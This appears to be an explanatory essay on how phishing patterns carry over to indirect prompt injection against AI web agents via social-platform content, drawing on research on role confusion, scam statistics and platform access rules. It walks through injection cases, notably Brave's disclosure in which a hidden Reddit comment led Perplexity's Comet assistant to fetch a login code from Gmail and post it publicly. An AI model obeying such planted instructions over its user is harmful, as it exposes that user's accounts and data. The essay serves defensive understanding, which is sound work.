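# Social platforms as a channel for prompt injection: how far the phishing pattern carries over to AI agents

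## Phishing, indirect prompt injection and the steps they share

Phishing is deceiving a person into giving up credentials, money or access by posing as someone trustworthy. Typically, a message that appears to come from a bank links to a copy of the bank's login page, which sends the victim's password to the scammer. The *phishing* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects definitions from about a dozen official documents. Most of them involve an email or a fake website, but phishing requires neither. Scammers also use social platforms, where the deceptive material can appear in a post, a comment, a profile or a direct message. Such material, written by a platform's users rather than its operator, is called user-generated content.

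AI systems now read this content too. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an AI agent as a system built around a language model that takes in information from its surroundings, tracks a task over many turns, plans, and changes things through outside tools. A web agent mainly uses a browser to read web pages and act on them for a user, for example by clicking, typing or sending messages. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes a cycle in which the agent receives the user's task and the current state of the page, returns one browser action, and then receives the updated page. The benchmark runs agents on copies of six sites, including LinkedIn and Gmail, because such sites are full of reviews, comments, posts and bios that anyone can edit.

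This arrangement exposes AI systems to indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in outside content that a system reads during a task. The system may then follow those instructions as if they came from its user. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) contrasts this with direct injection, in which the attacker types the commands directly into the AI system. David C gives an example of indirect injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a language model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

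The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. A few months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form. Until then, most people had assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot with a search engine also takes in text from strangers, and they named social media posts among the places where an attacker could plant instructions. They tested this on mock applications with email, search and memory, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, using web pages stored on their own machines so that nobody else would encounter them. The planted instructions steered the systems, often for the rest of the session. These demonstrations produced no failure rates, and the models are now long out of date, but the diagnosis that such systems blur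 the line between data and instructions has lasted better.

### Why a model can take reading matter for an order

Before each step, the software around a language model builds one sequence of text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps, and the text of the page the agent has just opened. It splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates one likely token after another until it has produced an answer or a command to the browser. The user's request and a stranger's comment on the page go through the same calculation.

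SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Developers prevent this by sending commands and user data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, because it only ever predicts the next token.

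Developers label the parts of a model's input with special markers, which show where each message starts and whether it comes from the developer, the user or an outside tool. Training teaches models to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a web page. Indirect injection would mostly fail if models went by these labels.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how four mid-sized models internally represent the labels that mark where text came from. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user's request but carried the label for outside content. The classifier still rated it as user text, with an average probability between 76%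 and 88% depending on the model, so the style had overridden the label. These ratings also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command was rated least user-like and 70% of the time when it was rated most user-like. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injection largely by recognising familiar attacks, and that they keep poor track of where text came from. This would explain why models with near-perfect scores on standard tests still fail against people who keep adapting their attacks.

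For the big commercial models, the evidence comes from their behaviour. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave six of them malicious tasks, both as real user requests and as outside text imitating those requests. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the tasks when the request was real and 47.8% when it was imitated. Across the six models, the imitation worked between 63% and 104% as often as the real request. The test favoured the attacker because the planted text reached the models unchanged, whereas some real tools would filter or alter it.

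Edelman and colleagues also explain why models miss a rule that a very small network could implement. In ordinary training conversations the markers and the style nearly always agree, so text labelled as the user's also sounds like a user. A model that relies on style therefore gets the right answer, and training does not correct it. On this account the confusion is learned, and better training or design might fix it. David C is more pessimistic and thinks the problem may never be fully solved. According to Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, nobody knows yet whether a model can be fully protected while trusted commands and untrusted text share one channel.

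Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that misuses its authority in this way. Such a program holds authority from two sources, cannot keep them apart, and so uses one party's authority on another's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at the computing firm Tymshare. A user named the company's billing file as the destination for a program's debugging output, and the program, which had permission to write there for other reasons, wiped out the billing records.

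A web agent fits the description well because it reads text from anyone who can post and often works in a logged-in session. In such a session, the site already accepts the user, so whoever controls the browser can act as that user.

### Six steps from post to harm

Phishing and indirect prompt injection follow the same steps on a social platform. Both use a lure and a payload. The lure is content that draws a reader, human or machine, towards an action that serves the attacker. The payload is the part that does the damage, such as a fake login page, a malicious file or an instruction addressed to an AI system.

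1. Someone posts a lure.
2. The lure reaches a reader, who may be a person scrolling through a feed or an agent that opens the page in the middle of a task.
3. The reader believes it. For an agent this is shorthand: the system carries on as if the text were true, or as if its user had written it.
4. The reader acts, for instance by entering a password, following a link or sending a message.
5. The attacker gets something out of it: credentials, money, private data, or the use of an account.
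6. Someone takes the lure down, whether the platform, the owner of the page or the attacker.

Writers on phishing have long split it up in a similar way. An older column in *Communications of the ACM* lists what the bait has to do: look real, reach a suitable target, ask for something reasonable, get the unwary to suspend disbelief, and "clean up after the catch". *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes seven stages of attacks on AI systems: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and action on the objective. "Kill chain" is security jargon for a series of stages that a defender can break at any point. In this scheme, prompt injection is the first stage, when malicious text enters the AI system. By then, a social platform has already hosted the lure, perhaps promoted it, and put it in front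 of a reader, so a chain for platforms has to start earlier.

Separating the steps also shows that the third does no harm by itself. An agent that falls for a lure must also have the means to act on it, just as a clerk who believes a con artist can hand over money only if the till is unlocked. The sixth step may matter less for agents than one would hope. Greshake and colleagues had a chatbot in one of their mock applications save part of an injection to its long-term notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and then the instructions took effect again. Taking down the original post would not have prevented this, because the instructions were already in the chatbot's notes.

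### Three things an agent can meet on a platform

Bad content on a social platform comes in several kinds, and they work on an agent in different ways. Three harmless examples:

- A scam written for people: a post with a copied shop logo tells readers that they have won a gift card and should sign in to claim it.
- An instruction written for machines: a comment under a soup recipe asks any AI assistant that reads it to answer in rhyme.
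- False information: a post gives the wrong closing time for a museum, and the agent passes it on to its user.

Only the soup comment is prompt injection in the strict sense. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes prompt injection as instructions placed in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. The museum post contains no instruction, and the agent that repeats it is doing its assigned task badly. The gift-card post contains a request, but it is addressed to every reader, so an agent that signs in on the fake page with its user's password has fallen for ordinary phishing.

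Usage is often looser than this. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), written four months earlier for a general audience, groups "misleading content or harmful instructions" together and gives the example of a flat-hunting agent that recommends a listing because of deceptive content in it. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind researchers separate the two in their catalogue of traps for agents, with hidden instructions in one class and content that skews an agent's reasoning through emotional or authoritative language in another.

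The distinction matters most for interpreting test results. Tests of injection usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system did what the attacker wanted. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) uses a different measure because its subject is false content. The experimenters plant one, three or five false passages, written in the style of a professor, a news agency or a rumour, among the ten that an agent retrieves. They then count how often the agent's verdict is wrong, excluding cases in which it declines to give one, so an agent could ignore every planted instruction and still score very badly.

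Some cases are on the border between prompt injection and advertising. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a seller controlled only the text attached to its own product. That text included general directions to promote the product and to connect it with whatever the agent knew about its user. The agent then matched the user's real preferences to the product's real features. Acceptance of the product rose in all 18 combinations of test environment and simulated user, and the average increase per environment ranged from 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points. Language models played all the users, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. By the strict definition this is injection, because the text contains instructions for the agent, yet the user sees a relevant and accurate recommendation. If the text only praised the product, without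 the instructions, it would be advertising.

### What "carries over" can mean

OpenAI has repeatedly likened prompt injection to fraud against people. In a December 2025 post about Atlas, its AI browser, the company compared the long fight it expects against prompt injection to the one against online scams that target humans. Fortune (2025) quoted its forecast that prompt injection, like those scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder called the comparison misleading. Both views may be partly right, because the phishing pattern can carry over to agents in at least three senses.

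One question is whether comment threads, which can deliver scams to people, can also deliver instructions to AI agents, and whether attackers use them that way.

Phishing and prompt injection also share methods of persuasion. Phishers rely on authority, urgency and social proof, which is evidence of other people's approval, such as votes, followers and friendly replies. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, language models fall for flattery, false urgency and appeals to groupthink that would not fool a schoolchild. At a deeper level, both attacks impersonate someone the target trusts, such as the bank in phishing or the user in prompt injection. But a person who senses that something is off can stop and call the bank. The essay calls this an interruption reflex and lists its absence among the engineering flaws of current models.

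Two of the standard protections against phishing are source filtering, which blocks or allows content based on its domain, link or account, and training people to spot fakes. One could plausibly argue that neither has a counterpart for agents, because the dangerous comment sits on a well-known site that no filter would block, and language models can't attend awareness training. In a 2026 article, OpenAI borrows a different precaution from customer support, where companies cap the refunds that any one employee can give because they expect customers to fool staff now and then.

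The answers could differ. The same thread could carry both phishing and indirect prompt injection even if they used entirely different tricks. Agents could also fall for exactly the tricks that work on people and still need quite different protection.

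## How lures reach people on social platforms

A scammer on a social platform first needs an account. The cheap way to get one is to make or buy a fake. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) examined the underground market that supplied fake accounts to Twitter spammers. The other way is to hijack an account somebody already uses, which comes with a history, a photo and a list of friends. *Consequences of Connectivity* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2014) identified 14 million victims of hijacking on Twitter and tracked how it spread through people's social ties.

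The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the news agency's 2025 investigations of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They include the case of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force who lost access to her Facebook account in October 2024. Posing as her, the hijacker posted a fake employee badge with her face on it, claimed to have a cryptocurrency qualification, and over the next few weeks offered her friends a share in her supposed riches. She and dozens of her friends repeatedly reported the account to Meta. A former army officer who had once worked with her lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline. The officer told Reuters that he thought he was talking to a trusted friend, so "my guard was down". Meta declined to comment.

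### From the feed to the fake page

A lure can go out as a post, a direct message, or a reply under somebody else's post. A scammer who replies needs no followers, because the thread already has readers. Scammers can also buy ads. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's analysis *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), this gives them the same tools a real business has for targeting people by age, interests or shopping habits.

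Ranking systems then determine how many people see the lure. Platforms tend to favour content that they expect people to click, watch or answer, and a lure that provokes a reaction can look like a popular post. This effect is documented for ads. According to internal Meta papers that Reuters obtained, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because the personalisation system treats a click as a sign of interest.

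Readers also look for signs that other people trust the account. The University at Buffalo's *Social media alert* (2014) called fraud through fake profiles "farcing" and warned people not to rely on a photo or a list of contacts when deciding whether to accept a friend request. It said the trick spreads by social contagion, presumably because each person who accepts the fake friend adds a name to the contact list the next person sees. The FTC describes a more elaborate, recent version in which WhatsApp groups are full of "successful investors" whose testimonials are all invented.

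Most lures then have to get the reader off the platform, because the scammer can't build a copy of a bank's login page inside a Facebook post. They do this with a link, often one from a shortening service that hides the final address. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, describes a growing number of fraud sites that show the fraud only to people who arrive from a particular place, for instance by clicking on a comment under a TikTok video. Everyone else sees a harmless page or is redirected, so a moderator who pastes the address into a fresh browser window may well find nothing wrong.

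Victims usually lose their money or passwords on the page that the link opens. On a fake login page they type in a password, and on a fake shop they pay for something that never comes. Fake investment platforms take longer. The victim opens an account, watches imaginary profits grow and may be able to withdraw a small sum, which builds enough confidence to put in a large one. Some frauds need no outside page, such as a romance scam in which the scammer invents a crisis and asks for money in the chat.

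### Why email filters don't catch it

An email from a stranger passes through a mail server that belongs to the recipient's employer or email provider. The server can check whether the sender's address is genuine, compare the links with lists of known bad ones, and hold the message back. A direct message on Instagram goes from the platform to an app on the recipient's phone without passing through that server, so only the platform's own filters can stop it. Text messages also get around email filters and reach the victim directly, according to Matthew Harris of Crane Authentication, an anti-fraud company, in APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026).

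Checking the sender also helps less. A mail server can sometimes spot a forged address, but a message from a friend's hijacked account really does come from that account, so there is no forgery to detect. Some employers block the whole platform, but few people would accept that on their own phones.

Scammers still use email. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the third quarter of 2026. Email filters also have gaps. In the same period, messages that imitated the domains of familiar business services showed the risks of letting some mail override security settings. Social platforms give scammers an additional route, and an obvious one to try when a good mail filter blocks their messages.

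### How much of it there is

APWG's best-known figure, its count of phishing attacks, is a poor measure of phishing on social platforms. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) records 1,069,681 attacks in that quarter, 10.1% more than in the first. An "attack" means a distinct phishing site, which APWG identifies mainly from links in emails that its members and the public report. A thousand comments linking to one fake page would therefore count as one attack, or none if nobody reported the link. The count is incomplete even for email, because some mail systems treat users' reports as dangerous and refuse to send them.

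The social media figures in the same reports come from ZeroFox, a company that looks for threats to its customers on the big platforms. It sorts what it finds by type:

| Share of threats on social platforms | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 34% | 43.8% | 32.7% |
| Scams | 52% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| Unauthorised logo use | 10% | 16.9% | 14.4% |
| Piracy | 1% | 2% | 19.8% |
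| Phishing | within "other" | 3% | 3.5% |

The fall in impersonation's share between the two quarters of 2026 does not show that there were fewer cases. Piracy, which means illegal copies of films or software, grew from 2% to almost a fifth of the total, reducing the shares of impersonation, scams and unauthorised logo use. APWG says in its commentary that impersonation became more prevalent in the second quarter, which could be right if it means the number of cases, but the report doesn't include case numbers. The top two categories also overlap. A fake profile of a bank manager is impersonation, and it becomes a scam when the "manager" asks for money. ZeroFox itself describes the two as deeply intertwined.

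Phishing's share is tiny mostly because ZeroFox uses the word for conventional theft of login details and files most other deception under scams or impersonation. ZeroFox also suggests that scammers are moving away from stealing credentials. The share may also be small because the fake login page sits outside the platform, so ZeroFox can find only the lure on the platform itself.

The growth rates in these reports are large but hard to interpret. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the threats that ZeroFox found rose by 571% in Meta's ads, 294% on Reddit and 106% on LinkedIn. Threats on Reddit had risen by only 7% the quarter before. APWG warns that these figures are growth rates, not incident counts, so the 294% rise on Reddit could have started from a small number. ZeroFox monitors platforms for paying customers, so a new customer with many impostors could also raise the figures.

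The FTC instead measures money that people in the US report having lost. Losses to scams that began on social media were $2.1 billion in 2025, about eight times the $261 million of 2020. They had reached $1.5 billion by 2023 and have grown more slowly since. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) compares the 2025 total with $639 million for text messages and $569 million for email. People reported losing more to scams that started on Facebook alone than to scams by text or by email.

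More than half of this money, $1.1 billion, went into fake investments. People reported shopping scams most often, and over 40% of those who lost money to a scam on social media had ordered something they saw in an ad. In many of these cases, the victim willingly paid for a product or investment that did not exist, which is not phishing in the narrow sense because nobody stole a password.

The true losses are almost certainly higher. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and the agency collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown. The data also depend on victims remembering where the contact began, and they leave out people who gave away a password but have not yet lost money or have not noticed the loss.

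### What platforms earn from scam ads

Platforms earn money from the scam ads they run. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and dubious medicines. By a narrower estimate in the documents, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Its platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion of these ads every day.

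According to the documents, Meta also banned suspicious advertisers only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged likely scammers more to win an ad auction. Meta says the higher price makes scammers less competitive, and its spokesman Andy Stone said tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. However, Meta still earns more from each scam ad that runs.

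Stone called the documents "a selective view" of Meta's approach. He said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but he did not give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Both of these claims may well be true, and they are consistent with the documents.

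An episode with Chinese advertisers suggests that the volume of scam ads depends a good deal on how hard a platform tries to stop them. According to the second Reuters investigation, Meta calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team brought this down to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

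Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state filed its complaint on October 22, 2026, after similar suits earlier in the year by the Consumer Federation of America and Santa Clara County, California. Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped the scammers, and that banned advertisers can return as soon as they have a new email address or phone number. Meta had already argued in a September motion, covered in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping misleading content away from every user.

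Meta's own estimates suggest that most scam attempts on its platforms involve no paid ad, although ads have had most of the attention. A December 2024 presentation estimated that there were 22 billion such attempts a day, including fake classified ads, fake dating profiles, and false cures offered in cancer support groups. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

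### The name of a friend

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) describes a classic 2005 experiment at Indiana University that tested how much a familiar name adds to a lure. The researchers collected lists of friends from public pages on social network sites and matched them with the university's address book. They then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from one of their friends. The email linked to a site that asked for their university username and password, although its web address was plainly not the university's. The site checked each password with the university's real login service and kept no copy. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address.

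In the control group, 16% gave a valid password, compared with 72% of those whose message appeared to come from a friend. The difference was greatest among science students. None of the 17 science students in the control group fell for the message, but 77 of the 96 who received it from a "friend" did. After logging in, victims saw a notice that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later. Some came back and entered their password many more times.

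Jagatic and colleagues picked their targets partly by how much personal information they had made public, in order to resemble the victims a real phisher would choose, so the 72% can't be taken as an estimate for students in general, let alone the wider population. The university address in the control message may have made even the stranger look trustworthy, so the true gap between a friend and a complete outsider could be wider. The social networks supplied the friends' names, but the lure arrived by email, so the experiment measured the effect of a known sender and not of the platform. A scammer who hijacks an account today has both the friend's name and the friend's usual channel, as in the case of the Canadian recruiter's colleagues.

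After the study, the researchers told everyone involved what had happened and opened a blog for comments, which drew 440 posts in three days. Some commenters were furious, and none admitted to falling for the message, though a large share of the targets had. The researchers concluded that surveys that ask people whether they have been phished probably give figures that are far too low.

### Clicks come before blocklists

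Of the students who gave up their passwords, 70% did so within 12 hours. This speed is a problem for blocklists, which are shared lists of known malicious addresses, because someone has to find and report a bad link before it can be blocked for others.

*@spam* (Grier, Thomas and colleagues, 2010) examined 25 million links posted on Twitter and found that 8% led to phishing, malware or scams listed on popular blocklists. Much of the spam appeared to come from hijacked legitimate accounts. The clickthrough rate was 0.13%, or roughly one click for every 770 exposures to a link. This was much higher than the rates earlier researchers had reported for email spam, and exposures on Twitter cost spammers almost nothing.

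More than 90% of visitors reached a malicious page before the blocklists included it. According to slides by Grier and colleagues, 80% of the clicks came on the first day, so a blocklist that was even a day or two late missed most of them. Over 80% of the spam links also went through a shortening service. A filter that checked only the short address would miss the page behind it, even if that page was already on the blocklist.

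Oliver, Ke and colleagues (2014), some of whom worked for the security company Trend Micro, studied 500 million tweets from a two-week period and disputed the conclusion that blocklists were ineffective on Twitter. *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro, 2019) gives some support to both sides. Blocking caught some malicious links within six hours of the tweet, but many others went undetected for at least 20 days. The study also found 376 blocklisted links from the shortening service Bitly that had collected 991,012 clicks in total, an average of about 2,600 each.

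Twitter's click rates and blocklist delays from 2010 shouldn't be applied to X or TikTok in 2026, because the platform has changed too much. But a new link on a popular thread probably still gets most of its visitors early, before it is added to a blocklist, and the blocklist can only protect people who click after that.

### What the scammer needs from a person

These lures depend on getting a person's attention and then their trust. Most people scroll past most lures, so scammers post many of them, buy ads, and write posts that ranking systems are likely to spread. Trust makes people more likely to respond. In the Indiana study, they were four and a half times as likely to give up a password when the request carried a friend's name. Scammers also use hijacked accounts, copied logos and invented testimonials to gain trust.

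Then the person has to click, except in scams that stay in the chat. After the click, the platform can no longer see what they do, but a browser or a blocklist can still intervene. Even on the fake page, the scammer gets nothing until the victim types in the password or sends the money. The Indiana students could see in the address bar that they had left the university's site, and phishing training tries to get people to look there.

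## How posts reach AI agents and what agents see that people do not

A lure has to stand out in a feed to reach people, but it can reach an agent from any page the agent opens, even if it is neither interesting nor popular.

### Four ways in

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which washing machine lasts longest. The chatbot runs a few searches in the background, opens some of the results and writes its answer from them. If it opens a discussion thread, it reads strangers' comments. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* reports figures from Promptwatch, a firm that tracks chatbots' answers for marketers. On August 8, 2026, the share of ChatGPT's background searches aimed at a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%, and it has stayed near that level. The average number of searches per answer rose from about 1.08 to 1.83 on the same day. The programmer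 Simon Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, points out that these figures cover only the prompts that Promptwatch tracks.

The user may also ask a browser's built-in AI assistant to summarise a thread they already have open. The browser then sends the page's text to the model, including comments from strangers, which the user doesn't control.

Some platforms have their own assistant that searches users' posts. When xAI put its Grok 3 model on X, the assistant apparently looked up relevant posts for every reply. Willison's *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* describes a harmless demonstration by Fabian Stelzer, who posted instructions together with an invented word. When a later question to Grok contained that word, Grok answered with a short poem praising an AI product. The demonstration dates from early 2025, so today's Grok may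 well behave differently. Reddit's equivalent, Reddit Answers, retrieves posts and comments from across the site and condenses them into a single answer with quotations and links.

Finally, an agent can read a feed on a schedule, for instance to send its user a digest every morning. There is less evidence on this route. Wang and colleagues, who study agents that make suggestions unprompted, note that where hostile content enters varies a great deal between systems, and they list web pages, tool output and retrieved memories. A scheduled agent differs in that its user is probably doing something else when it reads the feed, and so can't interrupt it.

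### How often AI search draws on Reddit

Most of the numbers come from companies that sell "generative engine optimization", which means helping brands appear in chatbots' answers. They run large sets of prompts and count the links. These companies profit if marketers think the subject is important, and each uses its own prompts, but in the first half of 2026 they agreed that Reddit was cited most. Peec AI's *Most cited domains in AI search* ranks Reddit first among 30 million sources cited in the US in March, ahead of YouTube and LinkedIn, with Facebook eighth. EMARKETER's *Reddit Is the Top Cited Domain Across ChatGPT Search, Google AI Mode* (2026) also ranks Reddit first, based on 325,000 prompts that the marketing-software firm Semrush ran in January and February.

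Reddit's share of the citations varies far more than its rank. *Reddit Is the #1 Cited Domain in AI Search* (Bertolo, 2026) quotes the tracking firm Profound's analysis of over 4 billion citations. *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (Axios, 2026) reports Promptwatch's figures for ChatGPT. Another tracker, Brandlight, compared two weekly snapshots from the same month. The academic study *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) counted 396,188 citations in three chatbots' answers over 90 days.

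| Source of the figure | System | Period | Reddit's share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profound, quoted by Bertolo | All major AI platforms | Published July 2026 | 3.11% |
| Promptwatch, reported by Axios | ChatGPT Search | July 18 to August 7, 2026 | 3.83% |
| Promptwatch, reported by Axios | ChatGPT Search | August 14 to 17, 2026 | 0.52% |
| Brandlight | ChatGPT | August 9, 2026 | 1.94% |
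| Brandlight | ChatGPT | August 16, 2026 | 0.21% |
| *What Drives AI Citations?* | Gemini | 90 days, published October 2026 | 13% |

Three or four per cent is a large share for one website when chatbots cite thousands. The Gemini figure is much higher, perhaps because Gemini relied mainly on third-party sites in that study, whereas 64% of ChatGPT's citations were to the websites of the companies it was describing.

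In August, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by almost 90% in about a week, and the reason is still unclear. The change in background searches on August 8 came six days before the sharpest fall, so it can't easily explain the whole drop. Promptwatch said it couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection, but Brandlight's similar result makes that less likely. Reddit's share changed much less in Google's AI products. According to Search Engine Journal, one analyst traced a comparable drop in September 2025 to Google's removal of a setting that outside data providers used to fetch long lists of search results, so that drop may have had nothing to do with OpenAI or Reddit.

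Peec AI's *Reddit in AI search* found that Reddit makes up 71% of the non-brand domains ChatGPT names when it targets a particular site in a search, which fits badly with the rest of this. Either that count comes from different weeks, or ChatGPT was still searching Reddit but citing little of what it found.

As the second possibility suggests, citations are only a rough proxy for what a model reads. An injection can work as soon as the text reaches the model, whether or not the answer links to it. In the October study, Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers, which leaves open what it had read. Citations can also overstate how much an answer draws on a source. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit by Huang and colleagues, who ran 11,000 real queries and found that Google's AI Overviews cite social media but make relatively little use of it in their summaries. None of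 these studies looked for malicious comments, but they show how wide the channel is and that an AI company can narrow it within days by adjusting its search tool.

### Crawler blocks, login walls and lawsuits

Platforms restrict automated reading mainly to protect their data, which AI companies want for training and search, so any protection from injection is a side effect. Reddit is the best documented case. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, in 2024 it blocked most crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, and told AI companies to get a licence like those Google and OpenAI already had. In August 2025 it also stopped the Internet Archive from copying most of Reddit's pages, because AI firms could have taken the posts from there.

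Reddit has tightened these limits in the past few months. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit ends support for RSS feeds*, reported on September 30 that the company would close two of the main routes for software, RSS (a format that lets programs fetch a list of new posts) and free access to the API (the interface through which outside apps request data). According to the announcements quoted in Tsai (2026), *Reddit to Remove RSS*, RSS was to end on November 13, 2026, and public API access ends in March 2027. Both would have been convenient for an agent that reads a feed on a schedule. Reddit is keeping its current data agreements with licensed companies, according to the headline of MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026), but it has been slow to add new ones. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) describes a 21% fall in its share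 price after an earnings report that included no new agreements.

On October 29, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a move to a mainly logged-in site. Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*, writes that tests will begin in selected markets outside the US, and that nearly 59% of Reddit's daily users in the third quarter were logged out. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, writes that the homepage will stay open to everyone. Huffman said the move would improve the experience for users, strengthen the ad business and protect the site from scraping. The blogger Nick Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, finds two of these three reasons believable.

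Reddit is also suing Anthropic for breach of contract and four other claims under state law, alleging that Anthropic used bots to copy its posts to train the Claude models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that a federal judge sent the case back to a California state court in March 2026. That ruling decided only which court will hear the case. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that Reddit's user agreement lets bots visit the site but forbids scraping. An agent that opens one thread for one user seems closer to a visit, but the case is about bulk copying and the court may never address that question.

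In a second suit, Reddit accuses Perplexity, the data-scraping company SerpApi and others of getting around technical barriers, partly by collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results. If so, a comment can reach an AI system that Reddit has blocked. On July 31, 2026, MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported that those claims could go ahead. Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss* stresses that this was an early-stage ruling and that Google had lost with a similar argument against SerpApi.

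All of these measures work best against a program that visits the site by itself, but a browser assistant works alongside the user, on the user's computer and often with the user's login. Amazon tried to keep the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser out of its shop by telling Perplexity it was unwelcome and setting up technical blocks. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to attach a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued and won a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, overturned it on August 4, 2026.

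WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The browser fetches the page, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, and the servers send back directions. Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's, so legally the user "accesses" the site, with the assistant's help. The ruling covers only the federal anti-hacking statute and its Californian counterpart. A platform could still sue for breach of contract or trespass, as Reddit has done with Anthropic.

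A login wall can stop an anonymous crawler, which has no access to anyone's email. It does not stop an assistant working in a user's logged-in session, which is the agent that can do that user real harm.

### The Comet disclosure

Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, demonstrated such harm in the summer of 2025. It was developing its own AI assistant and examined Comet for comparison. Chaikin and Sahib describe the findings in *Agentic Browser Security*.

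In the demonstration, a comment on a Reddit post contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader chooses to reveal it. The user opened the post and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating the comments from the user's request, and the model followed the instructions in the comment. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and had Perplexity send a one-time login code there. It then read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the original comment. Anyone who saw that reply in time could have taken over the account.

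The user did nothing after asking for the summary. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading the user's data on another, so a Reddit comment can't be used to read a Gmail inbox. That defence didn't help here because the assistant had the same access as the user. The attacker's instructions arrived through Reddit and the stolen data left the same way, and the attacker needed no server or fake login page.

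Perplexity's repairs took several rounds:

- July 25, 2025: Brave found the problem and reported it.
- July 27: Perplexity acknowledged the report and put in a first fix.
- July 28: Brave tested again, found the fix incomplete and sent more details.
- August 13: A final test suggested that Perplexity had closed the hole.
- August 20: Brave published its account.

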